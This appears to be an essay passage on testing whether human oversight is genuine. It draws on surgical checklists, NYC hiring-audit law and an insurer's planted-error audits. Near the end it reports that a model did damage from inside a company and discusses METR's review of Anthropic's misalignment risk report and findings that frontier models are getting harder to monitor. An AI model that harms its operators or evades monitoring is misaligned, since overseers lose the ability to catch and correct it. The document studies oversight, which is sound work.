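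Two dozen anonymous sources cannot show how many employees share these fears, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Their accounts still deserve weight because they describe tests outsiders cannot see. Anthropic's reply is sound but incomplete. A model can do damage from inside a company, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, but neither company's published response settles whether its executives understand the risks as well as the people who run the tests.

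A board could investigate that privately by asking the staff who test a model to record, before each important decision, whether they would go ahead and what evidence would change their minds. Directors would read these answers, without names, alongside the executives' recommendation. If most testers object but the executives want to proceed, the executives should have to answer the objections in writing first. The insurer can do the same with its ten reviewers before it launches a new version of the claims system, though with so few people, someone outside the claims department should summarise the answers.

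## Test whether acceptance is real

The insurer now has named owners for its decisions, a two-hour hold and a channel for concerns. Its ten reviewers could still click "approve" on whatever the system sends them. To find out, the insurer has to check whether they catch the system's errors, because if asked, they would all say that they read the files, and most would believe it.

### Why paperwork cannot reveal decoupling

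Decoupling, the gap between formal policy and daily practice, can arise without anyone intending to deceive. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many posts, policies and programmes because lawmakers, courts, professions and the public expect a proper organisation to have them. They bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they help with the work.

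Problems start when a general rule conflicts with the demands of a particular job. Suppose the insurer's policy requires a person to examine every referred claim, but the quota leaves too little time. Dropping the policy would alarm the regulator, enforcing it would slow down payments, and inspecting the work closely would only put the failure on record. The comfortable solution is to keep both and avoid checking whether staff can meet them. Meyer and Rowan describe how organisations do this by leaving the work to professionals' discretion, setting vague goals, turning inspection into a ceremony and neglecting data on results. In one of their examples, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore how many they cure.

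A written policy is therefore poor evidence of oversight. Suppose that 98% of companies with real oversight have an AI policy, and so do 95% of companies that rubber-stamp. If half of all companies rubber-stamp, learning that a company has a policy raises the chance that its oversight is real from 50% to only

0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.95) ≈ 0.51, or 51%

A test that 90% of the companies with real oversight would pass, and only 10% of the others, would raise it to 90%.

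Certificates and attendance records have the same weakness. The startup that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied was already certified to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, before its developers had worked through what the EU AI Act would require of their product. The certificate showed that the company had processes for governing AI, but not that its developers knew about them. Attendance records, like those from the insurer's training course, show only who attended.

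Satisfaction scores can be misleading. Meyer and Rowan predicted that the more an organisation's structure comes from outside expectations, the more elaborately the organisation will display confidence and satisfaction. Reviewers who approve everything have an easy job and no arguments with the claims manager, so they may well be happier than careful ones. Researchers also rely heavily on what people tell them. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work.

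Meyer and Rowan proposed a theory but did not test it, and they did not regard these displays as fraudulent. Committed people often make things work informally, outside the official procedure. A reviewer who ignores the form but calls the customer's doctor may be the best on the team, so the insurer should measure whether errors get corrected as well as whether people follow the procedure. Meyer and Rowan also warned that inspection lowers morale, because it casts doubt on the assumption that everyone is competent and honest.

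### When hospitals reported 98% compliance

Surgery is a useful comparison because hospitals had to persuade busy, confident professionals to carry out a routine check, and deaths are easy to count. The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested it at eight hospitals in eight countries, comparing 3,733 patients treated before its introduction with 3,955 treated afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

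Each of these hospitals had a local leader, support from management, training and information about its own weaknesses. The researchers also measured behaviour by recording whether staff took six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges. Staff took all six for 34.2% of patients before the checklist and 56.7% afterwards, so even in this successful study more than four in ten patients did not get all six.

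Ontario then introduced checklists across the province, and from July 2010 its government required hospitals to report publicly how often they used them. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 215,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after checklists were introduced. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain, and the complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%. The results are compatible with a cut of up to 20% in the odds of death, but not with the near-halving reported in 2009. Yet hospitals across the province reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010.

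Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health wrote that the surgical checklist probably failed because "it was not actually used", in an editorial summarised in The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*. He pointed to a British study in which observers found 55% compliance with the checks before surgery and 9% with those after it. A Dutch hospital had fully completed its checklist for only 39% of operations. Leape also doubted that three months was long enough for an effect to appear.

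Urbach and colleagues accept that poor adherence may be the reason, but they argue that the checklist may instead do less than the early studies suggested. Staff may perform better when they know researchers are studying them, and journals are more likely to publish successes. Researchers who compare results before and after a checklist is introduced, without a control group, can also mistake other improvements for its effect. At the Dutch hospital, the odds of death fell only among patients for whom staff had completed the whole checklist, which seems to support Leape. But staff may skip items when a patient is already in trouble, so Urbach and colleagues attribute much of that pattern to differences between the patients.

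They also tested whether enthusiasm mattered, assuming that hospitals which adopted the checklist early were keener on it. The early adopters did no better than the late ones. This is some evidence against the idea that willingness is what's missing, although the date of adoption is a crude measure of willingness, and 37 of the 101 hospitals started in the same month.

Later data from Scotland look more favourable. *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland*, by Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues, studied the checklist as part of a national safety programme that began in 2008. Across 6.8 million operations between 2000 and 2014, deaths fell from 0.76 to 0.46 per 100 procedures, according to healthandcare.scot's *Deaths after surgery fall across Scotland* (2019). MDDUS's *Post-surgical deaths in Scotland fall by a third* (2019) reports a 36.6% reduction since the checklist was introduced. The study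 period is long enough to address Leape's complaint about Ontario, but the checklist was introduced with the rest of the programme, and Physician's Weekly (2019) describes the fall as only partly attributable to the checklist. Haynes had also led the 2009 study, and another of the researchers was a senior official in the Scottish government.

Poor adoption probably explains some, but not all, of the gap between the 2009 study's results and Ontario's. The death rate at the richer hospitals in the 2009 study fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not statistically significant, so Ontario had less to gain. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study that combined the checklist with team training, monitoring and coaching. Infections after colorectal surgery halved in that study, but deaths did not fall.

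Ontario's hospitals reported the 98% figure themselves, so it cannot settle the dispute. If independent observers had watched a random sample of operations, researchers would know whether the checklist was weak or unused. The insurer will face the same question if it introduces a reason field, reviewers fill it in for 98% of files, and the errors don't change.

### When companies decide whether a rule applies to them

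The Ontario hospitals knew that the rule applied to them, but New York City's Local Law 144 leaves employers partly to decide whether they are covered. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools have had to commission an independent audit for race and gender bias every year, publish it and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes per employer looking for these audits and notices. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice.

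The researchers could not conclude that this was lawbreaking on a huge scale, because the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion, for example because its score outweighs every other criterion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet that test, so two companies with identical software can reach different answers. A missing audit may mean that an employer has no such tool, believes its tool is exempt, or is hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance", since an outsider cannot tell whether the employer is complying. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

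The published audits may also overrepresent tools with good results. An audit reports impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators use 0.8 as a rough warning level, and only nine of the 386 published ratios fell below it. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market do worse, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The law sets no minimum ratio, but a low one could help someone sue for discrimination, so a lawyer may think it safer not to publish.

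The city did little to correct this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit. 100 Percent Bronx (2025), a blog that reposted the Comptroller's newsletter, adds that officials had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, the city flagged one problem across 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17.

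If the insurer lets each department decide whether its software counts as AI, it will create its own null compliance. The head of compliance should keep a list of every automated system and decide which ones need oversight. A department with no review records would then have to explain why it has none.

### Five ways to measure behaviour

Each of the following measures can expose rubber-stamping that a policy or survey would miss, but each can also mislead.

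| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the file | Fast reviewers may be skilled and slow ones distracted | Leave the file open during a coffee break |
| Override rate | Reviewers who almost never disagree with the system | The rate also falls when the system improves | Reverse a few decisions at random |
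| Planted errors | The share of known errors that reviewers notice | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones | Warn colleagues that a test is under way |
| Independent recheck | Errors that reviewers let through | The people who recheck also make mistakes | Choose easy files for the sample |
| Corrections upheld | Whether managers back their reviewers | Reviewers may attempt only safe corrections | Talk reviewers out of a correction before they record it |

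Review time is most useful at the extremes. A reviewer who approves a 20-page file in 40 seconds hasn't read it, but a 15-minute review time shows only that the file was open. Setting a minimum time would make the measure worthless, because reviewers would wait before approving.

The override rate is easy to collect, but it doesn't show whether reviewers are overriding the right decisions. Suppose the system gets 27 of 600 decisions wrong and reviewers override nine of the 600. The override rate is 1.5% however they choose the nine. If they know what they are doing, they could correct nine errors, but if they pick files at random, they will on average correct fewer than one and spoil eight or nine sound decisions.

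The share of corrections that managers uphold should be read alongside the number of corrections proposed. If the share rises from 90% to 100% while the number halves, reviewers have probably stopped proposing the corrections that cause arguments.

### The insurer plants 50 errors

Suppose the insurer now has people check 600 claims a day, the 300 the system refers and 300 others chosen at random. For ten working days, the head of compliance adds five planted errors a day to the queue. Each is an old claim with a known answer, changed personal details and a wrong decision attached. The software blocks any letter or payment on these claims. Reviewers know that the company runs such tests but not when. The company has promised to judge only the team as a whole, because each reviewer sees about five planted errors, too few to judge one person by.

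During the test, reviewers also send compliance a private note each day listing any file that looked wrong, even if they approved it. An error counts as caught if a reviewer reverses the decision or lists the file. The test therefore measures whether reviewers notice errors, including those they don't dare to correct.

The reviewers catch 30 of the 50, or 60%. The standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4/50) ≈ 0.069

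so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%. This is far better than rubber-stamping, though it would be a mistake to celebrate if next quarter's figure were 66%.

The insurer then rechecks real work. Experienced handlers re-decide 600 claims, drawn at random from those that reviewers had checked in the month before the test, without seeing the system's answer or the reviewer's. They find that the system had decided 27 wrongly. The reviewers had overridden only nine of the 600 decisions. Even if all nine were genuine corrections, they corrected at most

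9 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.33, or 33%

If three of the nine were sound decisions that a reviewer wrongly reversed, the share drops to 22%.

#### Errors that people notice but leave alone

If the team notices 60% of errors, it would have noticed about 16 of the 27. It corrected nine at most, so reviewers may have spotted seven or more errors and approved them anyway, as one would expect if they had learned that the claims manager resents corrections. In that case they need a manager who lets corrections stand, and more training would waste money because they already know what a bad decision looks like.

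But the same figures have several other possible explanations:

- **The planted errors were easier.** If reviewers notice only a third of real errors, they may be correcting every one they notice.
- **The reviewers knew about the test.** One odd date in a file could have alerted all ten of them for the fortnight.
- **Some corrections left no record.** A reviewer may have telephoned the claims department, which reissued the decision without logging an override.
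- **Chance widened the gap.** The difference between 60% and 33% is 27 points, with a margin of about 22 either way, so the true gap could be as small as four points.
- **The handlers made mistakes.** If they wrongly rejected just 2% of the system's sound decisions, about 12 of the 27 "errors" were not errors. Nine corrections out of the remaining 15 would be 60%, the same as in the test.

The handlers' mistakes are the easiest to rule out. A second handler can independently re-decide the 27 disputed files in about seven hours, at 16 minutes each. The head of compliance can make the next test harder by planting real errors that reviewers missed in earlier audits instead of inventing new ones. An auditor can find unrecorded corrections by comparing the system's original decisions with the letters customers received.

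The insurer can test for silence by asking for the private notes in an ordinary month. If a reviewer lists a file as doubtful but approves it, and the recheck finds an error, the reviewer noticed but did not act. If the notes are empty, the reviewers probably did not notice. Reviewers who expect trouble may also leave the notes empty, so someone outside the claims department should ask them about a few of the missed files too.

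### When willing people cannot do the job

All this testing assumes that willing reviewers can do the job if the company lets them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) disputes that. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found that the policies assume people can do this. The evidence suggests that people often cannot. They accept wrong outputs because of automation bias, and when they override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse.

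The second part of the argument is that if people cannot catch the errors, requiring them to do so protects nobody and makes a flawed system look safe. An agency that would hesitate to let an algorithm decide alone will adopt it once a person has to approve each decision. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and its vendor can blame that person. Sincere acceptance would make this worse, because a board that trusts its reviewers will worry less about the system than one that suspects they are there for show. On this view, the insurer may have spent months building support for a control that gives false comfort.

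The insurer's figures show how this could happen. Suppose that without reviewers, the directors would have accepted at most 15 wrong decisions a day, and would have insisted on a better system or less automation to stay within that limit. Because ten people check the claims, the directors accept a system that makes 30. About 28 of these reach a reviewer. If reviewers correct a third of them, about nine, then 21 wrong decisions still go out each day. Customers would be better off with no reviewers and the limit of 15. Review leaves customers better off only if reviewers correct more than 15 of the 28, or about 54%.

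Willing people sometimes fail because they are tired. Green also told the Financial Times that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule, as Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports. The insurer's reviewers now have 60 files a day at six minutes each. To see whether their attention fades, the insurer could plant half of the errors in the morning and half in the late afternoon. Suppose they catch 18 of 25 in the morning (72%) and 12 of 25 in the afternoon (48%). That 24-point drop has a margin of error of about 26 points, so a single test cannot confirm it. Four quarterly tests with the same result would cut the margin to 13 points. The insurer could then justify shorter shifts, or move the disability refusals to the morning.

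The recent experiments on rewards and feedback described earlier give Green some support, because even the people who did best with the puzzles accepted most of the AI's faulty advice. But the rewards and feedback did make a difference, so people's ability to oversee a system seems to depend partly on conditions an employer controls. The experiments were short, and none followed reviewers through months of routine files.

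Green is right about the burden of proof. His remedy is to make institutions responsible instead of relying on individual overseers. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would then review and approve the case before the agency adopted it. An insurer does not hold public votes, but its risk committee can require the same justification and evidence. Before a new version of the claims system goes live, the ten reviewers should be tested with planted errors of the kind that version makes. Unless they catch and correct enough of them, the committee should judge the system by its error rate before review.

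This would sometimes lead the company to drop human review and spend the money on a better model or on automating fewer decisions. Someone who cares about customers should be willing to accept that, even after working hard to win support for the reviewers.

### What an outside check adds

The insurer's tests work only if the insurer can establish the right answer afterwards. Frontier laboratories often cannot, because they have to judge what a model might do as well as what it has done. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, reported that frontier models are getting harder to oversee.

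Outsiders therefore have difficulty assessing a laboratory's assurance that its oversight works. In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, which roughly means models pursuing aims their developers did not intend.

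METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. Limited capability stops being reassuring as models improve. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

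The conclusion alone showed that both organisations considered the risk low. The review added an independent view of why it was low, using evidence the public could not see. It was still a judgement rather than a measurement, and an outside reviewer depends on the company for access to the most important material.

The insurer can hire an outside firm to do a modest version of this each year. The firm could draw 60 files from the complete list of decisions, including those the handlers had already rechecked, and decide them afresh. At 16 minutes a file, that is 16 hours of work. A sample of 60 is too small to estimate the error rate well, but the firm should also investigate what explains the rate. If fewer wrong decisions reached customers this year because the claims were simpler, the reviewers may be no better than before, and the directors should know that before they approve the next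 version of the system.
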